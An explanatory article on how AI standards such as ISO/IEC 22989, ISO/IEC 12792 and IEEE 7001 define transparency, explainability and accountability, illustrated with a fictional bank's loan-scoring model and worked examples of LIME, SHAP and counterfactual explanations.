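# Transparency, explainability and accountability in AI standards

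## What AI standards mean by transparency, explainability and accountability

Lawmakers, customers and the public commonly want transparency, explainability and accountability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Roughly, a system is transparent if the people concerned receive the information they need about it, and explainable if someone can explain in understandable words why it produced a given output. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for what the system does. Technical standards are documents in which committees of experts agree on terms, methods and requirements, so that buyers and suppliers use terms in the same sense. Most are voluntary, although contracts and laws can refer to them.

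In a fictional example, a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job and past missed payments to produce a score from 0 to 100. The bank has decided to lend only to applicants who score 60 or above. One applicant scores 54, and a loan officer turns her down. A full account of the refusal has to cover both the software company's model and the bank's choice of cut-off.

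### The core vocabulary

Most of the terms come from *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This definition covers the loan scorer. The document also defines roles around a system. In the example, the software company is the AI producer and provider, the bank is the AI customer, the applicant is the AI subject, and the financial regulator is a relevant authority.

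The working page *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, from the ISO/IEC working group on trustworthiness (JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), collects the main definitions and compares twenty published and planned documents. Trustworthiness, the broadest term, is defined as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision, can be affected by it, or believes that it affects them, so the applicant counts even if she is mistaken about the model's part in her refusal. The definition requires verifiability, so a bank that treats every applicant fairly but keeps no evidence of doing so falls short.

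ISO/IEC 22989 has two entries for transparency, one for organisations and one for systems. An organisation is transparent when it communicates its relevant activities and decisions to stakeholders in a form they can understand. A system is transparent when "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders", and a note gives examples such as performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. The bank's reasons for choosing 60 as the cut-off belong under the first entry and the model's error rate under the second. Both entries include a warning that disclosing the wrong information can breach security, privacy or confidentiality.

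Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. A note to the definition adds that an explanation answers "Why?" but isn't meant to show that the course taken was the best one. If the bank tells the applicant that her debts lowered her score, it has explained the score but has not shown that lending to her would have been a bad idea.

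The formal definition of accountability ("state of being accountable") is nearly empty, and the notes supply the meaning. According to the notes, one person or body is accountable to another for something, through particular means and by particular criteria, and the responsibility can rest on regulation, agreement or delegation. Applying this to the bank requires specifying who answers to whom, for what, how, and by what criteria.

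The meanings of interpretability and traceability are less settled. Interpretability usually means how far a person can follow how the model itself works, without a separate explanation. A scorecard that adds ten points for each year in a job is interpretable, but a large neural network generally isn't. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and what it did. ISO/IEC 22989 defines neither term, and the traceability row in the working group's matrix is blank for all twenty documents. This gap is odd because the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats traceability of datasets, processes and decisions as the means by which organisations become accountable.

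### Definitions that compete

Other documents define the same words differently, and the differences would change the software company's obligations to the bank. Transparency is the clearest case. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020) defines it as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used by the AI-based system". ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025), which sorts the information that a supplier can disclose, uses the word to mean that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system".

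If the software company sends the bank a readable summary of the model's purpose, error rates and known weaknesses but withholds the code and training data, it goes a long way towards meeting the ISO/IEC 12792 definition of transparency but barely meets the one in the testing document. If it instead hands over the code and data without explaining them, it fully meets the testing definition, but the loan officer learns nothing she can use.

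The two definitions come from committees with different readers in mind. Software engineers wrote the testing guidelines, and ISO/IEC (2020) aimed them mainly at testers new to AI, whose access to the inside of a system determines which tests they can run. Access is also easy to check, since a tester can either open the training data or not. The stakeholder definition is harder to check because somebody has to judge which information is "relevant" and who the stakeholders are. But it fits most people's reason for wanting transparency, and it allows for trade secrets and other customers' privacy, so it seems the better basis for a standard that has to serve applicants as well as engineers.

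The wording differs even within the stakeholder family. In ISO/IEC 22989, information is "made available" to stakeholders. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), cites that entry but uses "communicated" instead, and in ISO/IEC 12792 stakeholders "receive" the information. A notice on an obscure page of the bank's website would count as "made available", but the applicant probably wouldn't "receive" it if they never had reason to look there.

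Explainability and interpretability also have competing definitions. The testing guidelines define explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of "how the underlying (AI) technology works". By the second definition, a bank statistician who knows in general how neural networks learn has interpretability, even if she doesn't understand this particular network. The stricter 2025 draft defines "intrinsic interpretability" as a property of the model, whose structure or content must hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note, millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) do not usually qualify. The draft also ties explainability to "a given human audience", so a model can be explainable to the statistician but not to the applicant.

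Authors also disagree about which concept contains which. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, treats transparency as the broader concept, which includes disclosure and explainability. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for methods that others discuss as interpretability or transparency.

The rival definition of accountability is close to traceability. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of trustworthiness, adopted an older computing definition of accountability as the property that the "actions of an entity may be traced uniquely to that entity". A login record showing which loan officer pressed "decline" would meet this definition, but it would not establish whether that officer, her manager or the software company must answer to the applicant.

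The working group's matrix marks the 2020 definitions of all these terms as early working definitions, now deprecated. But in November 2026, VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from the German electrical engineering association, still defined transparency as access to algorithm and data. It quoted that definition next to a provision of the EU's AI Act that requires users of a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provision fits the stakeholder definition better.

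### Who writes the standards

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which take part through such committees. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 22989, 12792 and TS 6254, while SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, wrote the testing guidelines. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, Portail Qualité, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 under development.

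Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents there and 35 in preparation. The committee serves European needs and above all supports EU legislation. Some of its work is meant to become harmonised standards, and companies that follow these are legally presumed to have met the law. JTC 21 also adopts international texts, such as ISO/IEC 22989, which BSI published in Britain as *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). CEN approved the international text unchanged in June 2023, and the standards bodies of 34 countries then had until December to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This duty applies only to the standards bodies, so companies in those countries don't have to follow the document.

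The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, writes standards outside the ISO system. Its CertifAIEd series includes a specification on accountability (IEEE, 2022). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issues voluntary guidance for companies, chiefly its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

### How much weight a document carries

A reader who finds two conflicting definitions should first check what type of document each comes from. An international standard goes through the fullest process of agreement. ISO uses a technical specification (TS) when the subject is still developing or immediate agreement on a standard is not possible. It publishes the text for use and feedback and may later turn it into a standard. A technical report (TR) informs readers about topics such as the state of the art and sets no requirements. The access definition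 of transparency comes from a technical report, so VDE overstated its force by writing that a term from that report "shall be understood" in the report's sense.

Drafts carry even less weight, since the text can change before publication. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) was a draft international standard in July 2024 and a final draft in May 2025, and was published in November 2025. European drafts carry the prefix "prEN", which the three JTC 21 texts on logging, transparency and human oversight all still had in July 2026.

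In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a standard states that the bank "shall" record which version of the model produced each score, the bank does not conform without those records. If the sentence used "should" instead, the bank could skip the records and still conform, though an auditor might ask why. A normative annex is binding, while an informative annex offers guidance. The sample disclosure templates in ISO/IEC 12792 are in an informative annex, so the software company can design its own.

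Standards also differ in whether they describe a product, in this case the AI system with its data, performance and outputs, or concern the organisation around it. ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022), for example, deals with how an organisation governs its use of AI and largely leaves the technology aside. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, also belongs to this second group. It has the same structure as management standards in other fields, because *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (ISO/IEC, 2021) prescribes identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions for them all. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show the applicant that the bank has roles and procedures for managing its AI, but not whether the score of 54 was right.

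### Four people and one refused loan

The applicant wants to know that a model scored her, what counted most against her, and whether the bank had her facts right. She also needs the name of someone who can change the result. The model's average error rate over fifty thousand other people is of little use to her.

Before she decides, the loan officer needs to know what a score of 54 means, which applicants the model handles badly (perhaps the self-employed, whose income varies), and when she may overrule it. This information helps her decide how far to rely on the model, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes as one use of explainability.

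An auditor looks for proof that the bank has met a list of requirements. He will ask which version of the model was running on the day of the refusal, what tests it had passed, who approved it for use and where the records are. He would also check any plain-language letter to the applicant against what the model did. The regulator mostly sees the refusal as one of thousands. Her staff look for patterns, such as one group of applicants getting lower scores than another with the same finances, and they need to know which company bears which legal duty.

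One document would not suit all four well, because they need different information at different times. The auditor may need to see other customers' records, which the bank must not show to the applicant, and a full account of the scoring rules could teach dishonest borrowers how to pass. The officer needs guidance before the decision, but the applicant's explanation cannot be written until after it. The document would also have to be short enough for the applicant and complete enough for the auditor, though adding a summary could solve this smaller problem.

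### Where the properties come apart

The bank's case shows that transparency, explainability and accountability each require separate work. Even thorough documentation does not necessarily yield explanations, and explanations do not necessarily yield accountability.

Suppose the model is a large neural network, and the software company gives the bank a thorough description of the training data, test results and known limits, and lets the bank's engineers inspect every parameter. The system is now transparent by either definition, but nobody can tell the applicant why she scored 54, because none of this information shows how her debts and job history led to her score. To explain it, the bank would need a simpler model or a method for explaining individual results.

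A bank can have accountability without transparency or explainability. Its head of credit might take responsibility for every refusal, hear every complaint and pay compensation for mistakes, even if nobody understands the model. Applicants would have someone to turn to, but he would struggle to tell whether a complaint was justified, which is a good reason to want explanations and records too.

A decision can also be well explained without anyone being responsible for correcting it. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant a loan and correctly tells her that the debts on her record lowered her score the most, but those debts belong to another customer with the same name. When she complains, the loan officer replies that the model sets the score. The software company says that the bank supplied the data, and the bank's data department has no authority to reopen a credit decision. Although they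 can all explain the refusal, none of them has to correct it. The bank could fix this without changing the model by naming a person who must correct such errors and giving that person the power to reverse the decision.

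## From ethical principles to measurable levels of transparency, 2016 to 2022

By the end of the 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 of them in 2019 and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. But the principles rarely specified what engineers should build into a system or how to check that it was there. An IEEE working group under the roboticist Alan Winfield tried to specify both for transparency. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the group's draft, which they believed to be the first standard on transparency. IEEE published the final version in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021.

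### Principles, questions and threats

The standard grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles that IEEE first issued in 2016 and revised in 2019. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, the principles drew on the views of more than a hundred experts and held designers and developers accountable if their system produced harmful outputs. The transparency principle was that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". In the bank's case, this does not specify who should be able to discover the basis of the refusal, in what form, or for how long afterwards. *Ethically Aligned Design* also recommended a standard on transparency, and IEEE authorised the project in December 2016.

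The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI went into more detail in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements, including transparency and accountability, and divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. In 2020 the group turned them into a self-assessment list for organisations that develop or use AI. Its questions include whether the organisation can trace which data and which model led to a given decision, and whether it surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. The bank could use the list to discover that it keeps no record of model versions. However, it would be assessing itself, and the list sets no pass mark.

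ISO/IEC TR 24028, the 2020 overview of trustworthiness, describes threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it many times. It also covers bias and opaqueness, along with possible countermeasures. As a technical report it sets no requirements, and its scope excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. An engineer could therefore use it to identify dangers, but not to show that a system was transparent enough.

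Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argued in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability turns accountability into something engineers can build for. To hold anyone to account, an overseer has to connect what a system did with the people and choices behind it. Kroll's traceability therefore covers a system's mechanical operation, how it was made, for what purpose and why it behaves as it does. In the bank's case, a log entry showing the score of 54 would cover only the mechanical operation. The overseer would also need the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off at 60, the test results the bank had at the time, and the name of the person who approved it. Kroll drew software requirements from policy documents around the world, compared them with existing tools and found gaps between the two. He argues convincingly that accountability needs such records, although records alone don't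 oblige anyone to answer for what the system did.

### Five audiences, each with its own scale

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition is similar to the ISO/IEC definitions that refer to stakeholders, but it adds the requirements that the information be truthful and relevant to causes. In the draft, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

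The standard covers "autonomous systems", a term broad enough to include any software that makes decisions in response to data, even under human supervision. Its statement of purpose, reproduced in Standard.no's *IEEE 7001*, gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly causes a loan to be rejected. According to the statement, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong without transparency.

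Winfield and colleagues distinguish five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level from 1 upwards is a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it. The scale is "measurable" only in that it consists of yes-or-no questions in rough order of difficulty. The working group set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered and made the higher levels more demanding than practice at the time, with some relying on techniques still under research.

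For the public, level 1 requires that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since a robot's cameras may record passers-by.

Certification agencies first need a technical specification and evidence that the maker has verified the system (checked that it was built correctly) and validated it (checked that it was the right system to build). At level 3 they also receive a high-level model of the system, such as a simulation. The more demanding levels can also include source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and information about the origin and make-up of the training data.

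Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive, plus evidence about the company. Level 1 involves certified quality management, level 2 an ethical risk assessment, and level 3 ethical governance processes. For level 4, the company must keep complete audit trails of all three.

### The levels for users

Winfield and colleagues printed the user levels in a shortened form for robots. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quoted the general wording from an August 2021 draft and reported that the published standard made no significant changes relevant to the study. The last column below applies the levels to the loan scorer.

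| Level | Robots | Autonomous systems in general | What someone must build for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Barely any transparency, or none | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation | A plain guide to the score, with sample applicants |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A practice tool in which people change the figures of invented applicants and watch the score move |
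| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, answering in text or speech | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity | A function that returns the main reasons with each score |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | A function that scores a hypothetical case, such as the same applicant with half the debt, and explains the result |
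| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An explainer that follows the whole application and adjusts to the officer or the applicant |

A technical writer and a web developer could meet levels 1 and 2 without knowing how the model reached a particular score. Levels 3 and 4 require a method that links an output to its causes, which the working group's members considered beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. The user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive guide of level 2 instead of the manual of level 1. An assessor therefore has to list every level that a system meets, because the loan officer could not tell from "level 3" alone whether a manual exists.

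### The levels for investigators

The investigator levels are cumulative, apart from small changes of wording, and in effect they specify a recorder that improves at each level. The robot requirements again come from Winfield and colleagues.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident | A copy of the screens that the applicant and officer saw |
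| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | A dated and timed log of the application data, the officer's entries and the score |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions | The same log in a standard format, with the decision to lend or refuse |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions in the log as well | The factors behind each score and each decision |
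| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | A viewer that lays out an application as a timeline |

Level 2 is ordinary engineering, but Level 4 is much harder because the recorder needs access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface does not normally expose. The bank would have the same problem if the software company's interface returned only a number. It could log every score of 54 but could not add the reasons by itself.

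Level 3 depends on a logging standard, but in 2021 there was none for robots in general. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted one, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

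The draft includes a field for each decision and its reason, but makes it optional, along with the fields for sensors and motors. A robot could therefore follow the format without logging any decisions, so an assessor would have to check that part of level 3 separately. The draft does require the name and contact details of a responsible person. Two kinds of transparency also conflict in the draft. A robot could answer a user's "why did you just do that?" by reading its own recorder, but this would break the rule that data flows one way.

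### Specifying before the build and assessing afterwards

IEEE 7001 provides two procedures. In a System Transparency Specification (STS), a design team chooses the levels that a future system must reach for each group and gives its reasons. In a System Transparency Assessment (STA), an assessor examines an existing system and records the levels it meets, with evidence. Both use the same definitions, so readers can compare them to see where the finished system falls short of its specification.

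The standard does not specify how much transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding this through an ethical risk assessment, and the British standard BS 8611 sets out a method for doing one for robots. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a loan scorer could comply with only a decent manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant" and want the levels reported for each group.

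Their example of an STS concerns nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits such places and talks to staff, managers and cleaning contractors, then sets its levels:

- Users get levels 1 and 2, through a manual on use and maintenance and an interactive online guide. The company leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate.
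- The public gets levels 1 and 2. The robot will look like a machine and show where its sensors are, and the company will publish what data it stores, none of it personal.
- Certification agencies get level 3, with evidence of safety and validation and a simulation of the robot.
- Investigators get level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions. The company considers levels 4 and 5 inessential, since the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.
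- Expert witnesses get level 4. The company already has a quality certificate and governance processes, will carry out an ethical risk assessment, and keeps audit trails of all three.

The company then writes a product specification, assesses its ethical risks and repeats the process until the design is feasible and safe enough. The written reasons for stopping at a certain level of transparency are perhaps the most useful result, because a hospital that disagrees can challenge them before anyone builds the robot.

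Even if nextVac built everything on its list, a strict assessor might award only investigator level 2. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, but Winfield and colleagues name none for the cleaner and acknowledge that robots in general lacked one.

### Setting levels for the loan scorer

The standard includes a credit-scoring scenario, which Schor and colleagues reproduce. A loan company asks its scoring provider to explain decisions to applicants, and the scenario recommends user levels 1 to 3. It classes applicants as users, even though they never operate the system, on the grounds that they deserve a chance to understand the assessment and seek redress if it is wrong.

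The fictional bank could adopt those levels for applicants and add level 4 for its loan officers, who would benefit from testing how a change in income or debt affects a score. It might withhold level 4 from applicants to make the model harder to game, although honest applicants would find it harder to learn what to improve. The bank should ask for level 4 for investigators. The reasons nextVac gave for stopping at level 3 do not apply here, because the model learned its rules from data and one fault could affect thousands of people.

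Suppose the bank writes these levels into an STS and later carries out an STA on the system it receives:

| Group | Specified | Found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: applicants | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | Reasons for individual scores |
| Users: loan officers | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | Reasons, and a way to test hypothetical cases |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Certification agencies | 3 | 2 | A high-level model of the system |
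| Incident investigators | 4 | 2 | A standard log format, logged decisions and their reasons |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 | Governance processes, and audit trails showing who approved what |

Three of the rows lack reasons because the software company's product returns only a score. More staff training at the bank would not help. The bank has to ask the software company for a new function, and it would have had more bargaining power if it had put the specification into the contract before buying. The last row is mainly the organisations' responsibility, and the bank can start recording who approved the cut-off without changing the model.

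### Seeing inside a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had already questioned the idea behind such scales. They argued that looking inside a system is not the same as holding it to account, and listed ten limits of transparency. Disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to change anything. An organisation can hide important facts among many unimportant ones, and people can see a system's parts without understanding how it behaves. Systems also change, so examining today's version may not explain last year's decision. They therefore wanted overseers to examine the people, institutions and code together.

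The bank's mix-up over two customers with the same name illustrates their point about power. A log at investigator level 5 could show how another person's debts entered the applicant's file, but it would not give anyone the duty or authority to reverse the refusal. IEEE 7001 addresses some of their other points better. It requires information in a form that suits the audience, its logs preserve a record of past events, and its levels for expert witnesses cover the company's governance. Even there, the standard deals with whether evidence is available, and someone else has to decide who must answer for what it shows.

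A second weakness is that the yes-or-no test can pass a system that gives false explanations. Suppose the loan scorer tells the applicant that her debts lowered her score the most, when in fact her short time in her job did. The assessor would still find a working explanation function and award user level 3. The system could also reach investigator level 4 if its log recorded the same false reason but was otherwise in order. A false explanation breaks the standard's definition of transparency, but the level definitions don't require assessors to compare an explanation with what the model did. Researchers have developed separate tests of explanation methods for that purpose. Language models have since made fluent answers to "why" questions easy to produce, so the presence of an answer is weaker evidence of transparency than it was in 2021.

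Winfield and colleagues' paper partly answers Ananny and Crawford, though it does not mention them. They hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency, which leaves open whether it needs other things too. Their definition of transparency includes designers as a source of information because they think AI cannot be separated from the social and technical system around it. They also concede that a system-generated explanation is an interpretation that can introduce errors, and cite research by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. They still consider it worthwhile to assess learning systems that score badly, because a low transparency level exposes a gap.

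This is a good defence of using the levels to find out what a system lacks, but it is weaker support for a bank that wants to present a high level as proof that its explanations are accurate.

### What designers made of the levels

Schor and colleagues sought the views of people who would have to implement the levels. In late 2021 they surveyed 40 designers, developers and managers and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one of the standard's scenarios and one of user levels 1 to 3. Four considered the level appropriate as it stood, eleven accepted it under certain conditions, and seven rejected it.

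The credit scenario fared worst. All eleven interviewees who discussed it found the levels incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One objected that an applicant needs to know what to do next, and that information she can't act on is only the lender justifying itself. Another imagined a malicious engineer who had several true reasons for a refusal and chose to display the most offensive one, something the level would not prevent.

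The survey also cast doubt on whether the levels were in order of difficulty. Half of the 32 people who rated level 2 thought it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3, which is supposed to be harder. Level 5 was the only level that more people found difficult. When asked what hindered implementing the levels, 24 of the 40 respondents named lack of time.

These results are better evidence of whether designers would adopt the levels than of whether the levels help applicants, because no applicants were interviewed. The sample was small, mostly European and partly drawn from the lead author's own network, and few of the interviewees were native English speakers. The designers also judged short definitions without the detailed guidance a company might add. Still, their complaint that the levels were too vague to build from is consistent with the standard's stated limits, since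 it sets requirements but gives no advice on how to design for them.

### Use of the standard up to 2026

There is little public evidence that companies use IEEE 7001. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists it as free to access, so cost is not the obstacle. The OECD includes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which shows that the standard is available but not that anyone has applied it. Researchers have taken an interest in it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), for example, presents the standard's two procedures as a way to specify and assess transparency, but this does not show that companies such as banks or robot makers publish the transparency levels of their systems.

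Winfield and colleagues proposed that IEEE 7001 would be a success if it was applied to real systems and if it led to a family of more precise standards for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles, which would inherit its general definitions. In December 2025, IEEE's record (2022) still listed the standard as active but showed no further projects from the working group. IEEE can make a standard inactive if it has not been revised within ten years, which for IEEE 7001 would be around the end of 2031.

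## How AI decisions are explained, and what tests of the methods found, 2016 to 2022

IEEE 7001 requires a system to give reasons for its decisions but does not specify how to produce them. Researchers published the best-known methods between 2016 and 2018, and later standards such as ISO/IEC TS 6254 draw on them. Most are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is finished. The alternative is a model simple enough for people to read directly. Researchers also began to test explanations for faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect what produced the output.

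A smaller version of the bank's model makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the bank scores small loans on only two features (inputs), income and arrears, and lends to anyone who scores at least 550. A reference applicant with typical finances scores 600. The applicant from the earlier example has a lower income and more arrears, and scores 500. The table shows the model's scores when the bank swaps her details into the reference application.

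| Income | Arrears | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 600 | Lend |
| Applicant's | Reference | 580 | Lend |
| Reference | Applicant's | 560 | Lend |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 500 | Refuse |

Her income alone lowers her score by 20 points and her arrears alone lower it by 40, but together they lower it by 100. She loses the remaining 40 points only because she has both problems, and the methods differ in how they treat those 40 points.

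### LIME: a simple model of one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, so a simple model can stand in for it there. LIME only needs to submit inputs and read outputs. The bank could therefore use it even if the software company's product returned nothing but a number. The procedure has five steps:

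1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Submit each copy to the scoring model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a sum in which each feature has a coefficient.
5. Present the largest coefficients as the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the simple model that minimises a sum of two quantities:

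$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model, *x* is the applicant, and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. The term 𝓛 measures how badly *g* reproduces *f* near the applicant, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is.

The choice of neighbourhood can change the explanation considerably. If the bank gives the four rows of the table equal weight, the best-fitting sum assigns −40 to income and −60 to arrears. If it gives almost no weight to the reference applicant, who differs from the real applicant in both features, the coefficients become −60 and −80. These add up to 140 points, although the real applicant is only 100 points below the reference. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that LIME's explanations are also uncertain because it samples the altered copies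 at random.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful simple explanation may not exist if the AI model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. A loan officer who sees only the coefficients can't tell whether the fit is good.

LIME can still expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

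### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

LIME's inventors chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the features are the players and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. To find a feature's share, one adds it to every possible combination of the other features, notes how much the score changes each time, and takes a weighted average:

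$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any subset that leaves out feature *i*. The expression *f*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

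With two features there are only two orderings, so each change has a weight of one half:

- Income: ½ × (580 − 600) + ½ × (500 − 560) = −40
- Arrears: ½ × (560 − 600) + ½ × (500 − 580) = −60

The two values add up to the full gap of −100. In effect, the calculation splits the 40 joint points evenly between income and arrears.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The effects add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and a missing feature gets a value of zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's value does not fall (consistency). This is a good argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing a score among features, but it does not show that applicants or loan officers need the score divided.

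The values also depend on the reference. If the bank chose a reference applicant with the same arrears as the real one, arrears would get zero and income −60. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature and exceeds a million at twenty features, so software usually estimates the values. It often treats features as independent, so it can end up scoring people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still counts Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explainability, but notes that they are hard to estimate as defined and that some software departs from the definition. An auditor who wants to reproduce the −40 and −60 therefore needs to know the reference, the software and its settings.

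### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have made the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without the lender having to reveal how its model works. They were responding partly to a dispute over whether EU data protection law includes a right to an explanation.

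To find a counterfactual, software leaves the model unchanged and searches for an altered input *x′* that makes this quantity small:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises scores far from the target *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, then adding up the results. This puts pounds and missed payments on a comparable scale and tends to leave most features unchanged.

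An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a crude distance measure, the search produced a counterfactual in which one student had a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual American maximum. With the recommended measure, the search changed exam scores but not earlier grades. It also changed the race of both black students in the sample to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues cautioned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

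The loan example has two simple counterfactuals. With the reference income the applicant would score 560, and with the reference arrears she would score 580, so either change would win approval. The Shapley values could mislead her. If she read −40 as the number of points she lost because of her income, she would expect to reach only 540 by raising it, and might give up. She would actually gain 60, because the −40 is an average that includes the case of someone without her arrears.

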